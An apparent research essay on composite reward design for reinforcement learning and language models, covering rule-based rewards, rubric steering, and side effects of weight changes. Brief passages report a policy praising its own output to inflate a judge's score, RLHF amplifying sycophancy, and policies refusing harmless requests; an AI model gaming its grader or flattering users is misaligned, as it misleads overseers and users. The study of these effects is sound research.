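In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) considered agents made of modules with different and possibly conflicting goals, where an arbitrator combines the modules' preferences into one choice of action. They argued that no arbitrator can be fair to all the modules if the modules' scales are incomparable.

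The argument treats modules as voters. Multiplying one module's scores by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged, so a fair arbitrator's choice shouldn't change either. If every module can be rescaled independently, the sizes of the scores carry no usable information, and only the rankings remain. Arrow's theorem then applies. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

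- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If all voters prefer X to Y, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order X and Y.
- No single voter always decides.

Combining components by majority vote can leave no best answer to reinforce. If three components rank three answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

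The usual reply to objections based on Arrow's theorem is that the theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, and reward designers have more than rankings to work with. Reward components differ from voters because one team builds them for one purpose and can decide what a point on each scale is worth. Once the team has made the scores comparable, the rule can use the sizes of score differences, and a weighted sum can satisfy the theorem's remaining conditions.

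This reply seems right for a reward that one team designs, but someone still has to choose the common scale. GDPO equalises the spreads of the scores, which makes them statistically comparable but doesn't determine how much a safety violation should count. The reply is also weaker when different people design the components. Gupta, Anand and colleagues, in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, want modules to combine coherently even when separate authors have given them misaligned reward scales. Anyone who adds an off-the-shelf safety scorer to a home-made helpfulness scorer has the same problem. If the components represent groups of people with conflicting interests, they are much more like voters, and designers who set a common scale are deciding how much each group's interests count.

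### Combining policies instead

Liang and colleagues avoid mixing rewards during training. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. All of the policies share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. To choose each token, the program combines their scores for the possible next tokens:

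$$z^{*}=\sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the scores from the positive and negative policies, and users can change the weights $\alpha_k$ after training. In one test with three rewards, giving each policy the largest weight led to the best result on that policy's own measure. However, every token requires computation from several models.

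The method also did well on benchmarks, though less consistently than the headline figures suggest. On the science questions, its overall score with one 1.5-billion-parameter model was 62.7, against 45.0 for GDPO, and much of the gain was in formatting. With a second model, the reported scores are 71.3 and 63.3, but the 71.3 depends on an average that was misprinted or miscalculated. The table gives that average as 58.5, but the three figures behind it average 47.6. Using the correct average lowers the overall score to about 65.9. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method led the best alternative by 0.6 points.

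In theory, mixing policies is closer to mixing rewards than the title implies. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy for a reward $R_k$ is proportional to $\mu\,e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\mu$ is the starting policy and $\eta$ sets how far training may move from it. Raising each such policy to the power $\alpha_k$ and multiplying the results adds the exponents, so the mixture is the ideal policy for the weighted sum $\sum_k\alpha_k R_k$, minus the penalty that the negative policy represents. Someone still has to choose the exchange rates between rewards by setting the $\alpha_k$. In practice, though, each reward drives its own update, and fixing a poor choice of weights no longer requires retraining.

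## The case for specifying a reward in parts

Splitting a reward into components takes effort. Someone has to write each part, pay to run it throughout training, and choose a combination rule. The engineering argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

- Graders answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones.
- Developers can test each part alone.
- When the guidelines for good behaviour change, developers can edit a rule instead of collecting new preference data.
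- Developers can reuse parts across models and training runs.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a system from OpenAI that provides evidence on all four.

### How OpenAI built a reward from propositions

A chat assistant should refuse some requests and answer others that only sound dangerous, such as how to steal a base in baseball. It can learn this from human ratings, but raters rely on their own habits when their instructions leave gaps. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

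Mu and colleagues started from written guidelines that assign each request one of three types of response. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal: a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. Someone who talks about harming themselves should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods. Acceptable requests call for a normal answer. The guidelines become a reward in five steps:

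1. The researchers write 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user.
2. For each type of response, ranking rules state which combinations of propositions are better. In a hard refusal, an apology with a statement of inability is ideal, the same refusal with a judgmental remark is worse, and disallowed content is worst.
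3. A grader, which is a language model with instructions and a few examples, answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature of the answer. Five more features estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five quality classes, from ideal to disallowed.
4. A linear model turns the features into a score. Training adds this to the score from a reward model that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness.
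5. A fitting program sets the weights so that the total ranks answers as the rules require.

The total reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ are the features and $w_i$ their weights. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one, flawed ones and an unacceptable one. For every pair in which the rules rank answer $a$ above answer $b$, the loss is

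$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,b)-R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,a)\big)$$

which is zero once $a$ leads by at least one point. Suppose someone asks for malware, and the helpfulness model gives 3 points to working code and 1 point to the ideal refusal. The loss is 3. If the grader's probability of disallowed content is 0.95 for the code and 0.05 for the refusal, a weight of about −3.3 on that feature brings the loss to zero.

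This fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers run it inside a larger loop of evaluation. Before training the policy, they use held-out comparisons to measure how often a flawed answer gets a higher total than the ideal one, and they can then add features or change the formula. After training, they evaluate the policy itself.

They compared the result with a policy trained only on helpfulness data and another trained on that data plus safety ratings from experienced annotators. Researchers judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, checked the answers to another 790 unsafe prompts.

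| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 | Unsafe prompts: safe according to Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

F1 usually combines a classifier's precision and recall. Here it is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, $2su/(s+u)$, where $s$ is the share of answers without disallowed content and $u$ is the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. A low value of either lowers F1, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. F1 doesn't measure how good the answers are or how politely the model refuses.

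The rule-based policy's lead of 1.3 points over the helpful-only policy could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8. But F1 probably overstates how well the helpful-only policy did, because the safety column seems to cover all 353 prompts, of which 283 were harmless. The gap is much wider on the unsafe prompts. F1 also counts both kinds of mistake equally. A developer who worries mainly about disallowed content could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human ratings, which produced none in the human evaluation.

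### Narrow questions and accurate grading

Mu and colleagues report that language models are more accurate when they classify one specific feature than when they rate an answer against an entire long guideline. They don't give figures for a direct comparison, but they do report the grader's accuracy on 518 answers that they labelled by hand. The average accuracy over all propositions rose with the grader's size, from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 68.1%, 74.8%, and then 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

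An accuracy of 43.8% on yes-or-no questions is worse than tossing a coin. The smallest grader was right about insulting language only 2% of the time. Few answers contain insults, so a grader that answered yes to almost everything would score about this low. Narrow questions therefore help only when the grader is good enough to answer them. The differences between propositions in the largest grader's results do fit the premise. It did worst (82.9%) on whether an answer is complete and accurate, one of the broadest questions on the list, and best (99.6%) on threatening language.

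Splitting a judgment also creates more chances for error. The reward for hard refusals uses 15 propositions. If the grader is right about each 93.6% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 15 right for only 37% of answers. A weighted sum can still rank answers correctly despite some of these mistakes. With the largest grader, a flawed answer scored higher than the ideal one in only 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for normal answers. Those rates are probably too low, because Mu and colleagues had used their graders to help select the answers in the comparisons, which made answers that the grader misjudges less likely to be in the test.

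*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) offers more recent support for dividing the judgment. The Qwen team trains models to predict what a computer environment will show after an action, such as a terminal's output after a command. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and its score is the average multiplied by 5. For some of the data, a program check also gives a score of 0 or 25. The team weights the judge's score and the check 9 to 1.

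Before settling on this design, the team tried two broader questions for the judge. The first was whether the prediction was closer to the real output than a prediction from the model's initial version, and the second was whether the prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training converged slowly with the first and barely at all with the second, but was stable with the five ratings and the check. However, the rejected rewards were based on yes-or-no answers, so the difference may be due to the ratings' finer scale rather than the narrower questions.

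Accurate verdicts on separate items also don't guarantee a better trained policy. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, training with a single rating worked better than training with item-by-item sums. Dividing a question may make each verdict more reliable, but summing the verdicts with fixed weights can lose information about how the items fit together.

### Testing one part at a time

The researchers used 518 labelled answers to test the parts. They ran the grader on one proposition, read its mistakes, rewrote the instructions, and repeated this until accuracy was high. The labelled set is small because it only has to test the instructions, while a set for training a reward model would have to teach the whole behaviour. The reported accuracy of 93.6% is probably a little high because the researchers measured it on the same answers they used to tune the instructions.

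Separate results can also reveal faults that an average hides. The second-largest grader was right 74.8% of the time overall, but only 29.1% of the time on whether an answer states an inability to comply. The next smaller grader was right 94.4% of the time on that proposition. A developer who saw only the averages would assume that the larger grader was better on every proposition, and would not know which instruction to rewrite.

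Mu and colleagues had a harder time finding a fault in their human-rated data. The first policy they trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. This happened because only a third of the harmless prompts in the data included a refusal that raters had marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The team then added refusals by hand and retrained the reward model.

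This is good evidence that testing early saves work, but weaker evidence for splitting a reward into parts. A developer can also test a single reward model before training with it, by comparing its scores for refusals and for helpful answers to harmless questions. Mu and colleagues published that comparison after finding the problem. A list of propositions helps mostly because the developer can use it to decide which tests to run.

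A further weakness is that these tests use a fixed set of answers, while the policy's answers change during training. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the policy learned to praise its own work in its predictions, for example by stating that an operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly, and the judge gave these predictions higher scores. No one would think to include such sentences in a test set until a policy had started writing them. The Qwen team responded by restricting the judge to the prediction itself, telling it to grade deterministic content by exact match, and relying on the program check, which praise can't influence.

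The check may have more influence than its share suggests. If the 9-to-1 ratio applies within each answer's reward, passing the check adds 2.5 points, as much as raising the judge's average rating by 0.56. When half the answers to a prompt pass, the check has an effective weight of 1.25. The judge's average ratings would need a standard deviation of about 0.28 to have the same effective weight.

### Changing a rule instead of the data

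Suppose the developers of the health assistant decide that it should stop recommending specific painkillers. With a single reward model, they would have to find the affected comparisons, have people label new ones, and retrain the reward model. If the reward uses propositions, they can add one about recommending a painkiller, change the ranking rules, and fit the weights again. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per response type were enough to fit the weights accurately.

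Their closest test of this premise used a reward model trained on outdated safety data. A policy trained with that model alone refused too many harmless requests and had an F1 of 87.7. Adding the rule-based reward raised this to 94.2 without any new preference labels. This and the other variants used a smaller policy, whose F1 with the standard rule-based setup was 94.1. When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 answers, to match the number they had labelled for the rules, F1 was 81.5. They describe this as a rough comparison because different people labelled the two sets.

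Specifying a reward in parts saves somewhat less work than it appears to. A new proposition needs instructions for the grader and labelled answers to test them on, and the policy still has to be retrained. Before reinforcement learning, the policy was also trained to imitate the ideal answers in the fitting data. Skipping this step lowered F1 to 92.2, so developers who change the rules should probably write new ideal answers too.

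The approach also requires a rule that someone can state. Mu and colleagues say it suits behaviour that divides into explicit, easily judged statements, and would be harder to apply to essay quality. They leave such qualities to the learned reward model and add rules for the rest. But if the helpfulness score is already higher for answers that name a painkiller, the new rule has to be strong enough to outweigh the difference.

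*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), which proposes rewards that people can inspect and edit, describes a similar limit in learned components. Methods that score an answer by its similarity to stored examples are easy to correct locally but generalise poorly to complex data. Deep networks generalise better, but editing them can damage other things they have learned. How easily developers can update a component therefore depends on how they built it.

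### Using a part somewhere else

Malomgré and Simoens use the term "Alignment Waste" for safety training that has to be repeated because its results can't be transferred to another model. They argue for rewards that developers maintain separately from any policy. Their paper sets out a research programme but doesn't test whether reusing these rewards works.

Mu and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They combined their rules with the helpfulness model, the outdated safety model, and the reward model trained on human safety ratings. Adding the rules to the last of these raised F1 from 85.7 to 93.9, mainly by reducing refusals of harmless requests. The same propositions were therefore useful alongside three reward models.

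However, the weights depend on the reward model, because the fitting loss contains its score. In the malware example, the reward model scored the code two points above the refusal, so the rules needed a weight of −3.3 on disallowed content to reverse the order. Another reward model might already score the refusal two points above the code, and then a weight of 0 would be enough. If developers kept the old weight with this more cautious model, a harmless answer that the grader gave a 30% probability of being disallowed would lose about one point. The policy could easily learn to refuse harmless requests like that one.

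In one experiment, the scale of hand-set class weights greatly affected the style of the policy's refusals. With weights between −1 and 1, only 2.9% of its hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by 10 raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights raised it to 76.7%. F1 stayed between 92.9 and 94.1 in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the difference.

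Some parts of a rule-based reward can therefore move to a new training run unchanged, while others need work:

| Part | What it depends on | What to do in a new training run |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions and ranking rules | The written guidelines | Keep them if the guidelines are the same |
| Instructions for the grader | The grader model | Test again if the grader changes |
| Weights | The reward model's scores | Fit again |
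| Total reward | All of the above | Evaluate again |

The written material is the easiest part to reuse and the easiest for people to read. The numbers are harder to reuse because they are specific to a particular combination of models.

How well a reward function works can also depend on the training algorithm and its settings. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent should spend as much time as possible fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, the new ranking barely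 correlated with the old one (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order). When they compared rankings of 107 reward functions between different learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

These agents learned from scratch, whereas a language model already has most of its abilities when reinforcement learning starts, so its results may depend less on the exact reward. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume, without a new evaluation, that a reward that worked in one training setup will work in another.

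### Reward components as software

Software can make parts interchangeable in a more limited sense. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) describe AlignTune, a toolkit in which every reward function has the same interface, taking a text and returning a number. A registry stores the functions under names such as "safety" or "medical_accuracy", and developers can add their own. A composite reward is a weighted sum of these functions, for example 0.3 for length, 0.4 for sentiment and 0.3 for safety. Each function can also have a threshold and a normalisation setting.

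According to Lyngkhoi and colleagues, TRL, an established training library that AlignTune can run on, leaves users to assemble and configure reward functions themselves. Reward code then ends up scattered across training programs, which makes it hard to tell which reward an experiment used. A registry helps with this, and makes it simple to rerun an experiment without one component or to record each component's score before the program adds them up.

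A shared interface only ensures that the program will run with a new component. It doesn't put the scores on a common scale, or ensure that a function named "medical_accuracy" can recognise bad medical advice. AlignTune comes with about 40 ready-made functions, so a developer can combine plausibly named ones into a reward in a few minutes, but testing them on labelled answers takes much longer.

AlignTune also lets developers use a composite reward to score a set of texts and then train a network to predict the totals. The network can replace the original functions during training. But it is a single reward model, so changing the weight on safety requires scoring the texts and training the network again. Mu and colleagues avoided this kind of step because a reward model can lose some of the rules when it learns them from examples.

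### Dividing the design work

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested whether people design better rewards for robots when they can work on one piece at a time. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every training environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people design a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common reward from these.

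Their method treats each designed reward $\tilde\theta_i$ as evidence about the true reward $\theta$. It assumes that the behaviour a designer's reward produces in environment $M_i$ is good according to the true reward there:

$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_{1:N},M_{1:N})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,M_i),\qquad P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,M_i)\;\propto\;e^{\beta R(\xi_i;\theta)}$$

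Here $\xi_i$ is the path the robot takes in environment $M_i$ when it follows the designer's reward, $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is the value of that path under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution. Each designed reward affects this distribution only through the behaviour it produces in its own environment, so a weight on vases provides no information if that environment had no vase. This makes the method different from adding or averaging the designed rewards.

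Thirty people used the method in a grid world, and sixty used it for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them, and people rated it as much easier. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 70% smaller.

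The advantage depended on how well the problem divided. It was clear when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, people had to weigh them all against each other each time, and the two methods did about equally well. The time saved was significant only with five environments, not with three, seven or nine. The participants had an easier job than most designers, since Ratner and colleagues showed them the behaviour the reward should produce.

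Ratner and colleagues divided the work by situation, while most composite rewards divide it by criterion. Mu and colleagues did both, with separate ranking rules for hard refusals, soft refusals and normal answers. Rubrics written for individual prompts divide the work by situation even more finely. The robot results suggest that dividing by situation helps most when each situation involves only some of the criteria, such as when a question about headaches doesn't involve drug interactions.

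Dividing by criterion has a different weakness. The agent adds up rewards over time, so numbers that each sound reasonable can still reward the wrong behavior. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to choose the four numbers for Hungry Thirsty. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. The best strategy under this reward is to stay at the water and collect 0.3 repeatedly without ever eating. Overall, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best strategy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

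Many participants also tuned their rewards too closely to one setup. Of the 22 whom Booth and colleagues could assess, 15 had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward kept an agent fed for about 138,000 time steps during training, while the submitted one did so for about 1,000.

Such trial and error is normal practice. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had used it for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving projects whose authors described their design process. These authors defined a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or features until the car drove acceptably.

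Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a model writes a reward as code, trains a simulated robot with it, and revises it based on the results. Most of these rewards are weighted sums. Later rounds mainly adjust the weights and improve results less and less. Automation therefore speeds up the search for weights but doesn't often lead to a different structure.

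A good score also doesn't show that the list of components is complete. In that comparison, a robot was trained with an automatically designed reward to scratch a patient's itch. It did well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

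## Whether changing one component changes only the behaviour it names

If the developers of the health assistant raise the weight on citations, they hope for more citations and no other change. Locality is the property that changing one component changes only the behaviour it names. The practical appeal of composite rewards depends heavily on locality, because a developer who can't predict what else an edit will do has to test everything again, even if the edit took only a minute.

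It is easy to assume locality because the components are separate, but they can be independent in three different ways:

- **In specification:** someone can write or edit one component without touching the others.
- **In scores:** across the policy's answers, a high score on one component is no guide to the score on another.
- **In effect on the policy:** after retraining with one component changed, only the behaviour it names is different. This is locality.

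Suppose an engineer writes the citation check and a group of doctors writes the safety criteria, and neither sees the other's work. The two components are then independent in specification. However, the assistant cites sources mostly when it draws on clinical guidelines, which list warning signs. Say half of its answers to the headache question cite a source, and 70% of those name the warning signs, compared with 30% of the rest. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.4, although neither specification mentions the other component.

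Now the developers raise the citation weight enough to multiply the odds of a citing answer by 2.7. The share of answers that cite rises from 50% to 73%, and the share that name the warning signs rises from 50% to 59%, which is a harmless side effect. But if half of the citing answers use unexplained jargon, compared with 20% of the others, the share with jargon also rises, from 35% to 42%. No component measures jargon, so this would happen even if the citation check were uncorrelated with every other component, which means that uncorrelated scores don't guarantee that changing one component changes only the behaviour it names.

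### How a weight change spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much training changes any given behaviour, in the ideal case where it finds the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. Let $g$ measure the behaviour, for example 1 if an answer uses jargon and 0 if it doesn't. Applied to an increase of $\delta$ in the weight on component $k$, their result becomes

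$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}\big(g,\,e^{\delta r_k/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{\delta r_k/\beta}\big]}\approx\frac{\delta}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(g,r_k)$$

where "old" and "new" are the ideal policies before and after the change and $\beta$ is the price of drift. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the behaviour tend to score higher on the component. In the example, jargon and citing have a covariance of 0.075 and $\delta/\beta$ is 1, so the approximation predicts a rise of 7.5 percentage points. The exact rise is 6.9.

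The formula applies to every behaviour, whether or not it has a component. A small change to one component therefore leaves the other behaviours developers care about unchanged only if the component's scores are uncorrelated with them. For larger changes, zero correlation is not enough, because the exponential gives extra influence to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect.

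The size of the shift also depends on how common the behaviour already is. For a yes-or-no behaviour that occurs with probability $p$, the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.01$. Correlated rewards therefore have little initial effect on a behaviour that the policy almost never shows.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or wrongly challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled new answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the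 number of samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicted.

The formula treats each prompt separately, though. In practice a single network answers all prompts, and what it learns on one can carry over to another.

### From Claude's constitution to 89 weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can steer a model by adjusting a few weights in a long list of rubric items. They started from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describes how the company wants them to behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into rubric items, which the researchers refined over several rounds into a list of 329.

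Some of the drafting rules were meant to keep the effects of weights separate. Each item had to cover one behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it. For instance, an item on political balance became two, one for how fully an answer argues the left's case and one for how fully it argues the right's. The list also had to be broad, because changing the weight on one behaviour might otherwise shift others that no item covered.

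Sycophancy and discrimination needed a different grading method because a single answer often doesn't reveal them. Praise for a poem, for example, may be deserved. For these items, the grader removes the user's opinion or the demographic details from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model, and scores how much the two answers differ in substance.

Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of the 329 items because many hardly ever applied in the experiments. They kept every item they planned to adjust, plus any other whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of answers.

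They trained three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). Each model supplied the scores and rankings for its own reward. It scored candidate answers on the 89 items, and it also ranked them with the whole constitution in its prompt, by repeatedly picking the best one left. The researchers then fitted one weight per item to about 800 of these rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The baseline reward $r_0$ is the weighted sum of the item scores.

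To steer a model, they changed a few weights:

$$r'=r_0+\frac{a}{2}\,\sigma_{\mathrm{pol}}\,(g_{\mathrm{right}}-g_{\mathrm{left}})+b\,\sigma_{\mathrm{harm}}\sum_{i\in H}g_i$$

Here each $g$ is an item's score, and $H$ contains four helpfulness items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult. The two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the baseline reward over the candidate answers to political questions and harmful requests, so $a$ and $b$ have comparable meanings across models. The setting $a$ ranged from −3 to 3 and $b$ from 0 to 1. There were also "infinite" settings, which select answers by the adjusted items first and use the rest of the reward only to choose among those that remain.

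For each setting, the modified reward picked the best candidate answer to each of 1,000 political questions and 1,000 harmful requests. The model then learned to imitate these answers, along with 500 general examples that were the same for every setting.

### Political lean, helpfulness and harm

Raising $a$ moved all three models towards conservative positions, and lowering it moved them towards liberal ones. The effect also appeared in seven areas left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. A separate language model rated the answers. By its ratings, the trained models covered a political range similar to that of existing commercial and open models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of it.

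The helpfulness experiment used only requests for which human annotators had judged the more helpful answer to be the less safe one. Raising $b$ while keeping the weights on the harm items fixed made all three models more helpful but also more harmful, including on categories of harm that they hadn't seen in training. Gaebler and colleagues present this as a way to choose a balance between helpfulness and harm, and it works for that purpose, but the effect isn't local to helpfulness. A developer who raised a weight labelled "helpfulness" and measured only helpfulness would miss the increase in harm.

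Gaebler and colleagues also varied the political and helpfulness weights together. Changing the political weights left harmfulness fairly stable. Raising the helpfulness weight mostly preserved the models' order by political lean, although it made some of them more liberal, especially Gemma under strong conservative weighting. The researchers conclude that the two adjustments work largely independently.

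It is not very surprising that harmfulness stayed stable. A political weight can change which candidate wins only if the candidates differ in their political arguments, and answers to harmful requests probably contain few of those. With the infinite political settings, the researchers left the political items unadjusted when choosing answers to harmful requests. So the experiment mainly tests whether learning to give more conservative answers to political questions changes how a model handles harmful requests. It mostly doesn't, which is useful to know because the same network learns both. Changing one behaviour alone is harder when both occur in the same answer, as helpfulness and harm do, and those two moved together.

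To look for broader damage, the researchers tested the models on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 200 prompts from IFEval. Scores were broadly stable across the settings, but samples this small could miss small losses. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error on 200 questions is about 6 points either way.

### The sycophancy weight in Gemma's reward

Gemma's fitted reward had a positive weight on sycophancy, even though the constitution Gemma used for its rankings discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because sycophancy had its own item, the problem was visible in the list of weights before any training.

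The correction subtracted a penalty on two items, sycophancy and "performative independence", which means moving away from what the user wants to hear. The second penalty matters for locality because a model penalised only for sycophancy could avoid the penalty by contradicting every user.

In the test, each model rated a text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked it. Training used poems and solutions to maths problems, with one candidate answer for each possible rating. As the penalty increased, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, which weren't in the training data. At the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in any of the existing models that Gaebler and colleagues compared. They attribute the remaining gap partly to grading errors.

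They also fitted a version of the reward in which desirable items can't have negative weights and undesirable items can't have positive ones. This prevents errors like Gemma's, and steering worked about as well. The checks for side effects of the sycophancy penalty were again MMLU and IFEval, neither of which would show whether the models had become colder or harsher.

### Gender bias in the labels

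In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues corrupted the data behind the weights instead of changing the weights themselves. The models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. Only the person's name and pronouns varied. The researchers took each preference that went against the stereotype and reversed it with probability $q$. The share of preferences that matched the stereotype rose from 52–58% at $q=0$, depending on the model, to 100% at $q=1$.

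Five neural reward models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, learned from the altered preferences and then selected answers for training. As $q$ rose, the resulting policies recommended stereotypical jobs more often. They also recommended films along gender lines, although the training covered only jobs. When the rubric reward selected the answers, both kinds of recommendation changed little.

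This is probably because the rubric measures whether demographic details change the answer, but not which group benefits from the change. A weighted sum of its items can capture a preference for the stereotype only indirectly, through other items that happen to correlate with stereotypical recommendations.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the neural models' additional training used only 400 job pairs, while the rubric's weights came from 200 job pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments. Some of the rubric's resistance may therefore be due to the unaltered rankings diluting the job pairs. The restriction also stops the reward from learning desirable preferences from labels, as well as unwanted ones, if the list has no item for them.

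The film results also show how far an effect can spread inside the policy, because the altered labels were all about jobs and the policies still applied what they had learned to films. The political steering extended to new topics through the same kind of generalisation, but in that case the spread was desirable.

### Live training and a length penalty

All of these policies learned from fixed sets of candidate answers. Each political question had nine, and each harmful request usually had four, ranging from a refusal to the original unsafe answer. Changing a weight could therefore only change which candidate won, whereas in live reinforcement learning the policy writes its own answers. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that training could change behaviours the rubric leaves out.

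The candidate answers probably also made it easier to change one behaviour without changing others. The researchers had the models write political answers that argued each side to different degrees, because ordinary sampling gave too little variety. This should make the scores for left-wing and right-wing argument less correlated than they would be in a model's ordinary answers. The evidence is also narrow, because the steering experiments adjusted eight of the 89 items and used one training run per setting.

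Max Lamparth, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier led a study of what can go wrong in live training, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a learned reward model and a length penalty. They tested two penalty strengths and no penalty, with four runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
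| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

A length penalty is about as precise as a reward component can be. It shortened the answers, but it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts.

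Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as the model doing less reasoning before it answers. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but the choice between them matters little for locality.

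Correlations from one setting don't always predict what happens in another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing personal conflicts, and found that answers endorsing the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that a length penalty would increase sycophancy, but sycophancy didn't change significantly on their test after training.

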